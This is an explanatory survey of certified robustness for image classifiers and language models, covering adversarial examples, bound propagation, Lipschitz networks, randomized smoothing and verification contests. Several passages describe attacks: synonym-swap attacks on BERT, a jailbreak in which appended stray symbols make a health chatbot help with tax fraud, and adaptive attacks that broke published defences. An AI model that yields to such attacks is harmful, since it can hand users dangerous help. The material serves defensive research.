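# Certifying language model behaviour and certifying image classifiers: what is guaranteed, how, and for which uses

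## What a certificate promises

In machine learning, a certificate is a proved statement about how a model behaves. It holds either for every input in a stated set or at a stated rate over a stated distribution of inputs. Researchers first developed certificates for image classifiers, where the usual guarantee is that no small change to a picture can change its label. They have since extended them to text classifiers and to language models that generate text, where the behaviour worth guaranteeing is often different. For example, a certificate might guarantee that a chatbot stays on topic, or that a filter still catches a harmful request padded with extra words.

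A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of categories. An image classifier takes a picture as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, computes a score for every category, and answers with the category that scores highest. A language model has no such list of answers. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until it picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives the three tokens of a short reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 in turn, the reply has probability 0.18.

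### Adversarial examples

Language models and image classifiers both fail on inputs that someone has built to make them fail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named these inputs adversarial examples. They took a correctly classified picture, chose a wrong label, and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce that label. They made the image classifier AlexNet label a series of altered pictures "ostrich", though to a person the pictures looked the same as the originals. Many of their adversarial examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different pictures.

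Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, about half still received the right label. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth that size left none correct. A good average over random tests is therefore weak evidence about the worst input. The weakness persists in convolutional networks, a standard type of image network, according to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

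An attacker on a text classifier has to replace whole words, because a word cannot be changed by half a per cent as a pixel can. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that deletes each word in turn to find which ones most affect the classifier's score, then replaces those with close synonyms until the label changes. One film review read: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" flipped the classifier's label between positive and negative. On a set of film reviews, the attack cut the accuracy of BERT, then a leading language model, from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about one word in six.

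Researchers disagree about whether such texts keep their meaning. In a sample of 100 altered reviews, human judges' labels matched those they gave the originals 92% of the time. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people judge the individual word substitutions of four attacks on BERT and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning. Both results can be right, since a review may keep its overall verdict when a word in it changes meaning. But what counts as "a small change" is much less settled for text than for pixels.

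An attacker of a language model that writes text wants a reply that the model should not give, rather than a changed label. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health-advice chatbot that refuses to help with tax fraud, then complies when a string of stray symbols is added to the end of the request. Such a prompt is commonly called a jailbreak. The attacker need not stay close to any original text, because a harmful reply is harmful whatever the prompt was.

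### Why passing tests did not settle the matter

Many researchers proposed defences and tested them against the attacks they knew. Most attacks on image networks follow the gradient, a calculation of how to nudge each pixel to raise the network's error. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine uncertified defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless, for instance by passing the picture through a processing step that has no gradient. The adversarial examples still existed, but attacks that followed the gradient could not find them. Because such a step barely alters the picture, Athalye and colleagues computed their gradients as if the step did nothing. With this and related techniques, they broke six of the seven completely and the other in part,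 under the same limits on the attacker that the defences' designers had set.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that later attacks overcame more than 50 published defences. It also predicts that language-model defences will not get the same scrutiny, because attacks on large models are so expensive. Within the year, however, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) attacked 12 language-model defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and none held up once the attacker adapted to it.

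A defender has to rule out every possible attack, because an attacker needs only one that works, and testing cannot do this. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) observe in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that passing a test shows at most that one specific attack failed. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and if an attacker may change each of them by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, there are more than 10<sup>140,000</sup> possible pictures. A proof can cover all of these pictures, which are far too many to test individually.

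### The four parts of a certificate

A typical certificate for a picture reads: "With 99.9% confidence, the voting system built around this network gives the label 'panda' to every picture within distance 0.5 of this one." Every certificate needs a behaviour (here, the label stays "panda"), a set of inputs (every picture within 0.5), a strength (99.9% confidence) and an object (the voting system).

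In this case, the certificate guarantees that the label does not change, whether or not it is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a wrong label can be certified too, even on a picture that an attacker has already altered. A classifier that gave every picture the same label would be certified on all of them but useless. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a system both classifies correctly and certifies to a given distance. If a system labels 80 of 100 unaltered test pictures correctly, and 60 of those 80 are certified to distance 0.5, its clean accuracy is 80% and its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 60%.

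For language models, even stating the behaviour to be certified is difficult. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, see little hope of principled defences for these models, because "harmful" has no formal definition and there is no limit on what an attacker may type. This is a good argument against certifying harmlessness in general, but it has less force against certifying narrower behaviours that can be specified exactly, such as a limit on the probability of each reply on a given list.

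A certificate covers the inputs allowed by its threat model, which specifies what the attacker can change and by how much. For pictures, the limit is usually a distance, and the certified radius is the largest distance for which the guarantee holds. Two common measures are the largest change to any single number in the picture and the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing four numbers by 0.25 each gives a distance of 0.25 by the first measure and 0.5 by the second, so a radius means little unless the measure is known. For text, the set may contain every version that an attacker can reach by swapping words for listed synonyms, or every version within a given edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. It may also contain every possible prompt, as in the work of Emde and colleagues.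 There is no guarantee for inputs outside the set. For example, rotating a picture of a panda by a few degrees changes many of its numbers, so a certificate for small pixel changes is unlikely to cover the rotated picture, even though it still shows a panda.

Some certificates hold with certainty, such as those from bound propagation, which computes limits on a network's values layer by layer. Others hold with a stated confidence, because part of the argument rests on random sampling. Cohen and colleagues, for example, accept a 0.1% chance that the certificate for a picture is false. That risk comes from bad luck in the sampling, and an attacker cannot raise it by choosing a particular picture. Both kinds of certificate are therefore worst-case guarantees, which cover even the input that a clever attacker would choose.

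A distributional guarantee is weaker for security because it covers only how often something happens when inputs are drawn at random. *Lumos* (2025), which certifies language-model systems, gives an example in which a program draws questions from a medical database, each asking which drug treats one disease and is unsafe for patients with another. A thousand such questions give a bound, at 95% confidence, on how often the model answers correctly. The bound offers no protection against a question chosen to make the model fail. Some guarantees about probabilities are stronger. Emde and colleagues limit the probability of a given reply for every prompt, which is a worst-case guarantee.

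A certificate applies to a particular system, which may include more than the model itself. The voting system in the panda example comes from randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer. The certificate covers that whole system, called the smoothed model, and the base model inside it may be as fragile as before. Emde and colleagues likewise certify a system that wraps a language model and can withhold its replies. Anyone who deploys the base model alone has no certificate, so the relevant accuracy and running costs are those of the whole system.

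### Soundness

A certification method is sound if it never issues a false guarantee, or does so no more often than its stated error rate. A sound method does not have to certify every safe input, and most do not.

The margin is the score for "panda" minus the score for its closest rival. If its smallest value over all the allowed changes is above zero, no allowed change can flip the label. *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) notes that finding this smallest value exactly is an NP-complete problem, and the exact methods it lists can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Most methods instead compute a number that provably lies below the true smallest margin. Suppose that margin is 0.3. A method that proves it is at least 0.1 can certify the picture. A cruder method that proves only that it is at least −0.2 cannot, even though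 its bound is correct and no allowed change can flip the label.

A missing certificate may mean that the input is vulnerable, or only that the method was too loose to prove it robust. An attack can help narrow down which. If a method certifies a picture out to distance 0.5 and an attack finds a picture with a different label at 0.8, the nearest picture with a different label is between 0.5 and 0.8 away. If the method is loose, a system that refuses every input it cannot certify will turn away some acceptable ones.

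### Bounding a probability by repeated trials

Certificates that rest on sampling need a way to get from a count to a guarantee. Suppose a model fails at some unknown rate *p*, and that in *n* independent trials it does not fail once. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a failure rate of 1%, a clean run of 300 trials has a probability of 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. Rates of 1% and above are thus hard to square with the result. Setting the chance equal to a tolerated error α and solving for *p* gives the upper limit

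*p* = 1 − α<sup>1/*n*</sup>,

which for α = 0.05 and *n* = 300 comes to 0.99%. No failures in 300 trials therefore give a 95% upper limit of about 1%.

When some trials fail, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would occur with probability α. Three failures in 300 trials are an observed rate of 1%, but the one-sided 95% limit is about 2.6%. By construction, a 95% limit falls below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time over repeated use, whatever that rate is. Lowering the limit from 1% to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million.

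Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use the zero-failure formula for early drug trials and warn against assuming a treatment is harmless because a small group showed no ill effects. In their example, if none of seven patients loses hearing, one can conclude with 90% confidence only that the rate of hearing loss is below 31%. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which 300 near-copies of one prompt would not be, and that they come from the distribution that matters.

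The same statistics can support guarantees of very different scope, depending on what the certifier samples. If it samples prompts, the result is the rate of a behaviour over prompts of that kind. In randomized smoothing, it samples random alterations of a single input, which it generates itself and the attacker does not control. The classifier's prediction on each altered input counts as a vote, and a theorem converts the vote count into a guarantee for every nearby input.

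### Certificates from regulators

In law and commerce, certification usually means that an authorised body has examined a product and approved it. The European Union's AI Act uses the word in this sense. An independent assessor, called a notified body, checks a system against requirements that include risk management, documentation and human oversight as well as robustness. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, the assessor must suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and its provider does not correct this in time. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed in Annex III.

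No one can withdraw a theorem about a fixed network, but the theorem does not carry over to the network's next version. An assessor might use it as evidence of robustness, but it would not cover documentation or human oversight. Cullen and colleagues worry that a company that misses the difference and believes its model is "certified" may see no need for any other security measure.

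## Image classifiers proved stable by bounding every layer

An image classifier is stable at a picture if no permitted change to the picture alters its label. In the most studied threat model, an attacker may change every number in the picture by up to a fixed amount, ε. With ε = 8/255, each colour value can change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A certifier can prove stability by calculating, layer by layer, how low and how high every value in the network can go across all permitted pictures.

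Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. This is usually the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Weighted sums alone would be easy to bound exactly, but ReLUs make this difficult because they follow a different rule on either side of zero.

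### A small network bounded three ways

For example, a network might take two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each between 0.4 and 0.6, and output ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) + ReLU(*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>). The output is the absolute difference between the inputs, so its true range is 0 to 0.2.

Interval bound propagation keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Each input here has a range with centre 0.5 and radius 0.1. If the values entering a layer have centres μ and radii *r*, and the layer has weights *W* and constants *b*, then the sums have centres *W*μ + *b* and radii |*W*|*r*, where |*W*| is *W* with each entry replaced by its absolute value. In the example, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub> both have centre 0 and radius 0.2, so each lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Applying the ReLU to both ends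 turns each range into 0 to 0.2. Adding the two gives an output range of 0 to 0.4, twice as wide as the true one. To reach 0.4, *x*<sub>1</sub> would have to exceed *x*<sub>2</sub> by 0.2 while *x*<sub>2</sub> exceeded *x*<sub>1</sub> by 0.2. The range includes this impossible case because the method bounds each neuron separately, without using the fact that both depend on the same inputs.

One remedy is to split a neuron into its two cases. If *x*<sub>1</sub> is at least *x*<sub>2</sub>, the second ReLU returns zero and the first lies between 0 and 0.2. If *x*<sub>1</sub> is smaller, the reverse is true. The output stays between 0 and 0.2 in both cases, which is its exact range.

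Another remedy, linear relaxation, bounds each ReLU with straight lines, which preserve the link to the inputs that intervals lose. Let *z* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>. Between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the line 0.5*z* + 0.1, which joins its values at the two ends. The other neuron receives −*z*, so its line is −0.5*z* + 0.1. The *z* terms cancel when the two lines are added, so the neurons' outputs sum to at most 0.2.

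In a classifier, these methods serve to put a lower limit on the current label's margin over each rival.

### Exact solving and convex relaxation

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made splitting practical for networks with a few hundred neurons. A network with *n* ReLUs can have up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> for 300 ReLUs, but Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It searches for an input that violates the desired property by extending the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. During the search, some neurons may temporarily break the ReLU rule. The program repairs them one by one and only occasionally has to split a neuron into its two cases. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no input violates the property.

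Katz and colleagues tried the method on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing the flight situation, rather than an image, and has 300 ReLUs. The team proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verification programs, still uses the same 186 problems but now limits each to 116 seconds (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

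Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so researchers working on images used faster, inexact methods. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) considered the set of all final-layer values that permitted changes to a picture can produce. This set is irregular, so they enclosed it in a larger convex set, which has no dents and is much easier to search. If the label is the same throughout the larger set, it is the same throughout the original. They also proposed flagging every picture the system cannot certify, which catches every adversarial example within the limit but flags some harmless pictures too.

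In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) used a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the original problem with an easier optimisation over matrices. For a network with one hidden layer, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, they proved that no attack with ε = 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) could push the error rate above 35%. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), they extended the idea to any ReLU network and obtained useful guarantees for three networks that had been trained without regard to the method. Earlier relaxations had been loose for such networks. Semidefinite methods require a lot of computation, however. In the survey by Li and colleagues, they scale only to CIFAR-10 (32-by-32 pictures in ten categories), while interval and linear bounds scale to the larger pictures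 of Tiny ImageNet.

### Training a network to suit its bound

Interval bounds are looser than these relaxations, but they take only about as much computation as running the network twice. Mirman and colleagues had already trained networks with such simple bounds. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) then showed that, with a careful training schedule, interval bounds could outperform more sophisticated ones.

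Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors. Gowal and colleagues used an average of two losses. The first was the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. The second was a worst-case loss, calculated by giving the right label the lowest score its interval allowed and every other label the highest. They began with ε at zero and only the ordinary loss. As training went on, they raised ε to its target and increased the worst-case loss's share of the average to half.

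This training pushes the network towards weights that give tight intervals. It discourages networks like the small one above, in which two neurons can never be large together but the interval bounds allow for it. A network that avoids such arrangements is easier to certify but has fewer ways to fit the data.

The results were the best at the time. Certified accuracy on MNIST reached 97.77% at ε = 0.1 and 91.95% at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it rose from 21.78% to 32.04%. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, it was only 6.13% at ε = 1/255. Random guessing would have scored 0.1%, since the dataset has 1,000 categories.

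In adversarial training, by contrast, developers attack the network as it learns and teach it the right labels for the altered pictures. This makes attacks harder but does not prove that none will succeed. Gowal and colleagues give the example of a handwritten eight that a network still classified correctly under an attack of 200 steps with ten restarts. An exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network read it as a two.

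Training with tighter bounds consistently gives worse networks, according to Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They cite earlier work that attributes this to the training loss, which becomes discontinuous and harder to minimise when the bounds are tighter. Current methods therefore keep the loose intervals but combine them with adversarial training. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the interval and adversarial losses. SABR computes intervals only over a small box around an adversarial example, which keeps them narrower. AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, also trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" network. These mixed losses no longer bound the true worst case, but the certificates remain sound because a separate verification program issues them after training.

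### Linear bounds with branching

The leading verification programs belong to the CROWN family, which combines linear bounds with splitting. A variation on the small network shows why both help. Let *z* again lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and let the output be ReLU(*z*) − 2 × ReLU(*z* − 0.1). The output's true maximum is 0.1, at *z* = 0.1, but intervals give an upper limit of 0.2.

For a linear bound, the first ReLU again lies below 0.5*z* + 0.1. The other ReLU has a minus sign in front of it, so it needs a line that lies below it. Any line *a*(*z* − 0.1) with a slope *a* between 0 and 1 will do. The output is therefore at most

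0.5*z* + 0.1 − 2*a*(*z* − 0.1).

With *a* = 0 the limit is still 0.2. With *a* = 1/4 the *z* terms cancel and the limit falls to 0.15, the lowest that any slope gives. The program α-CROWN searches for good slopes at all neurons together.

Splitting ReLU(*z*) into two cases closes the remaining gap. If *z* is negative, both ReLUs and the output are zero. If *z* is positive, ReLU(*z*) equals *z*, so the output is at most *z* − 2*a*(*z* − 0.1), which is exactly 0.1 when the slope *a* is 1/2. An attempt to prove that the output stays below 0.12 would therefore fail with intervals or lines alone but succeed after one split.

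On a real network, the program computes linear bounds for each case, drops the cases it has proved, and splits the others again until it has proved them all or found a counterexample. This procedure is called branch-and-bound, and graphics processors can work on many cases at once. However, linear bounds treat each neuron separately, so the rest of the calculation may not use the fact that *z* is positive in a given case. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how β-CROWN solves this by adding that fact as a penalty. For an upper limit, the penalty can be β*z*, with β at least zero. It cannot lower the limit where *z* is positive, so the bound remains valid for that case. But it lowers the limit where *z* is negative, so inputs from outside the case no longer inflate the result.

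The combined program α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP 2026 in July. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak had created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Eleven teams submitted programs, up from eight a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

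The problems range from aircraft control to power grids, and many of the networks are tiny by current AI standards. One set uses two vision transformers, which share the architecture behind most language models but have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). Their designers shrank them so that the programs could handle them. The largest image classifier, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems use it, and some of these allow the attacker to change only one pixel.

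### Certified accuracy and its price

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned the main training methods on a standard seven-layer network. At small values of ε, the newer methods are clearly better than plain interval training, which dates from 2018. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, progress has stalled. Properly tuned interval training certifies 35.35% of test images, while AD-CERT, the best ReLU network in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, certifies 35.84%. Only SortNet, a special architecture without ReLUs, does much better at this ε.

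The table sets the 2018 results of Gowal and colleagues beside the highest certified accuracies in the 2026 publications.

| Dataset and ε | Certified, 2018 | Highest certified, 2026 | Clean accuracy of that network | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.77% | 98.53% | 99.25% | Melis and colleagues |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.95% | 94.00% | 98.52% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | – | 66.04% | 83.54% | Ladner and colleagues |
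| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.04% | 40.39% (SortNet) | 54.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | – | 30.67% | 39.75% | Kaulen and colleagues |

Some of these figures are probably too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose their training settings by looking at results on the test images, as is common in the field. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with settings chosen on separate images, the results were worse in nearly every case.

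Certified networks also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Melis and colleagues compared theirs with the adversarially trained teachers, which had the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 88.67% for the teacher to 79.21% for the certified network at 2/255, and from 73.55% to 53.69% at 8/255. However, the verifier could not certify either teacher on any of the first ten pictures it tried, even with 1,000 seconds per picture.

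Verification can also take a long time, and time limits can distort comparisons between networks. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.58% of the test pictures for the CIFAR-10 network in the table. For a wider version of the same network, certified accuracy was lower, at 60.28%, but the program ran out of time on 14.33% of pictures. The share of pictures that are stable and correctly labelled could be between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower one, so these results don't show which is more robust. At 8/255, the program timed out on only about 1.3% of pictures for either network, so the gap between clean and certified accuracy consists almost entirely of pictures that an attacker can get misclassified.

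Checking the SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took Kaulen and colleagues 1,585 hours. A limit of 100 seconds per picture cut this to 227 hours without changing the ranking of the best networks. They therefore recommend training networks that are quick to verify over spending more time on the hardest pictures. Even 100 seconds per picture would be far too slow for a service that must certify each picture as it arrives.

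These methods also limit the choice of architecture. Cullen and colleagues note that until very recently the methods could handle few kinds of network beyond those with ReLUs. However, interval bounds also work for text classifiers, where the box encloses the numerical codes of a word's synonyms.

### Networks with a built-in limit on change

A network can also be built with a limit on its sensitivity. A function has Lipschitz constant *K* if its output never changes by more than *K* times the distance between two inputs. Suppose that the network's chosen label for a picture scores 0.6 higher than the closest rival, and that every such margin has Lipschitz constant 2. Then no picture within distance 0.6/2 = 0.3 can get a different label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a certificate takes only a single run of the network, so a service could issue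 one with every answer.

The usual way to find *K* is to multiply the layers' constants, but for an ordinary network the product is far too large to be useful. In the first small network above, the layer that computes the two differences has constant 2 and the final sum has constant √2. Their product is about 2.83, twice the network's true constant of about 1.41. The output is zero at the centre of the input box, and the corners are a Euclidean distance of about 0.14 away. The product therefore limits the output to 0.4, the same overestimate that intervals gave, while the true constant limits it to 0.2. The error grows with depth. For 20 layers with a constant of 1.5 each, the product is above 3,300.

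Designers keep the product small by giving every layer a constant of 1. They mostly use orthogonal matrices, which, like rotations, leave all distances unchanged. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to be slow, but *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) made it faster. It updates each matrix with a small rotation, approximated to save computing time, and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the training data. To combine information from neighbouring parts of the picture, the network shifts some of its values by one position, which also preserves distances.

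With these changes, Hu and colleagues trained Lipschitz networks of up to two billion parameters, where most earlier ones had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, the largest reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, with a clean accuracy of 57.0%. A version trained for radius 1, a common test for randomized smoothing, reached 22.4% certified and 41.0% clean, compared with 14.2% and 18.8% for the best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet categories, certified accuracy still rose with size, from 22.9% to 30.0% when the layers were made four times as wide. Standard transformers still can't be certified this way, because their attention mechanism has no straightforward Lipschitz limit.

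A radius of 36/255 is small. It allows one number to change by 36 steps out of 255, or all 150,528 numbers of a 224-by-224 picture to change by about a tenth of a step each. The Lipschitz results are hard to compare with those in the table because the two measure changes differently. To cover every change of up to 2 steps per number in a CIFAR-10 picture, a Euclidean radius would need to be about 111/255. At 108/255, the best LipNeXt network, trained with extra computer-generated pictures, certifies 55.8%, against 66.04% for the network in the table at ε = 2/255. But the Euclidean certificate also covers much larger changes to a few pixels, which the certificate in the table does not.

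### Errors in the certificates themselves

A proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that a formally verified program that calculated exactly still issued false certificates, because it reasoned about the ideal network and the network that actually ran used rounded numbers. Someone who controls a network's weights can exploit this to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. To prevent this, Murray calculates how far rounding could move the outputs for any input in the permitted set and allows for that in the certificate.

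Verification programs can also have bugs. At VNN-COMP 2026, programs lost 150 points for each wrong answer and earned 10 for each right one. The organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck, but 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 from an unfinished prototype called Agate. For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof is normally discovered only if another program finds a counterexample. Some of the competition's problems therefore contain counterexamples that their designers deliberately hid. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want to require every program to supply a written proof whenever it claims stability.

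## Image classifiers certified by adding random noise

Bound propagation follows a calculation through every layer, so its bounds become looser and the method slower as networks grow. In randomized smoothing, the base model classifies many copies of a picture, each with different random noise added. The certificate depends only on how many copies receive each label, so the base model can have any size and architecture. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the approach under the name PixelDP and used it for the first certified defence on full-sized ImageNet pictures. Researchers in this area put brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and mostly measure changes to a picture by Euclidean distance.

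### From privacy to robustness

Differential privacy is a way to publish statistics from a database without exposing any one person's record. The publisher adds random noise to the computation so that changing one record hardly changes the probability of any result. Formally, the probability of a result before the change is at most e<sup>*a*</sup> times its probability afterwards, plus *b*, where *a* and *b* are small constants.

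Lecuyer and colleagues treated a picture as the database and its pixels as the records. If the noise is large enough for the attacker's permitted change, the same inequality limits how far each label's average score can move. A score *s* can fall no lower than (*s* − *b*)/e<sup>*a*</sup> and rise no higher than e<sup>*a*</sup>*s* + *b*. For example, if *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.01, and the average scores are 0.8 for "panda" and 0.2 for its closest rival, then after any permitted change "panda" still scores at least 0.48 and the rival at most 0.34, so the predicted label stays the same. With scores of 0.7 and 0.3, the limits are 0.42 and 0.50, so the possible scores overlap and there is no certificate.

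This argument is valid, but it proves much less robustness than the noise provides. A year later, Cohen and colleagues stopped using differential privacy and worked out exactly how much robustness one can prove from the votes.

### The smoothed model and its radius

Let *f* be the base model. The smoothed model *g* gives a picture *x* the label that *f* is most likely to give to *x* plus Gaussian noise. The noise changes each number in the picture independently, by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If *f* gives the leading label to a share *p*<sub>A</sub> of all possible noisy copies and the runner-up to a share *p*<sub>B</sub>, then *g* gives the same label to every picture within the radius

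*r* = (σ/2)(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>B</sub>)).

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below *z*, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse. For example, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of draws fall below 2.33. With σ = 0.5, *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.99 and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. If *p*<sub>A</sub> falls to 0.80 and *p*<sub>B</sub> rises to 0.20, the radius shrinks to about 0.42. The privacy analysis would have certified a radius of only about 0.28 in the first case.

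To see why the formula holds, suppose there are two labels and an attacker moves the picture some distance in some direction. Noisy copies of the original picture form a cloud around it, and noisy copies of the altered picture form an identical cloud around the new position. The only known fact about the base model is that it labels a share *p*<sub>A</sub> of the first cloud "panda". The guarantee therefore depends on the smallest share of the second cloud that such a model could label "panda".

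Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved essentially this problem in 1933, for statistical tests. To construct the worst possible base model, we choose which noisy pictures it labels "panda". They must make up a share *p*<sub>A</sub> of the first cloud and as little of the second as possible, so we choose the pictures that are most common in the first cloud relative to the second. For Gaussian noise, this ratio depends only on how far a picture lies along the direction of the attack. The worst base model therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction, with "panda" on the near side and the other label beyond it.

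For the near side to contain a share *p*<sub>A</sub> of the first cloud, the boundary must lie σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) away from the original picture, which is 1.16 in the first example. An attack of size 0.5 leaves the centre of the cloud 0.66, or 1.33 standard deviations, short of the boundary, so "panda" still gets about 91% of the votes. An attack of size 1.16 puts the centre on the boundary and splits the vote evenly. Under an attack of the same size, any other base model with the same *p*<sub>A</sub> gives "panda" at least as many votes, so no attack smaller than 1.16 can change the majority. With more than two labels, the same reasoning also limits how fast the runner-up can gain votes, which gives the full formula.

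The flat-boundary model also shows that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because it is consistent with those shares and its smoothed version changes its label just beyond the radius. A real network may be stable much further out, but proving this would take more information about it.

Cohen and colleagues mention a later result that links smoothing to the Lipschitz networks of the previous method. For any base model, Φ<sup>−1</sup> of a label's vote share has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. With σ = 0.5, it can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the input must move at least 1.16 for it to fall from 2.33 to 0, where the vote is even. Smoothing therefore limits the sensitivity of any network, while designers of Lipschitz networks have to build that limit in layer by layer.

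### Counting the votes

Nobody can calculate *p*<sub>A</sub> exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it from a sample. In the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, the base model first labels 100 noisy copies, and the most common label becomes the candidate. The model then labels 100,000 fresh copies, and the certifier counts the votes for the candidate. Reusing the first votes would overstate support for a label that won partly by luck. The Clopper–Pearson method turns the count into a lower limit on *p*<sub>A</sub> at 99.9% confidence. The certifier uses this limit as *p*<sub>A</sub> and one minus the limit as *p*<sub>B</sub>, which simplifies the radius to σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>). If the limit is 1/2 or lower, the system abstains.

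With σ = 0.5 and 990 votes out of 1,000, the lower limit is 97.6% and the radius is 0.99. With 99,000 votes out of 100,000, the limit rises to 98.9% and the radius to 1.145, close to the 1.16 it would be if the true share were known to be 99%.

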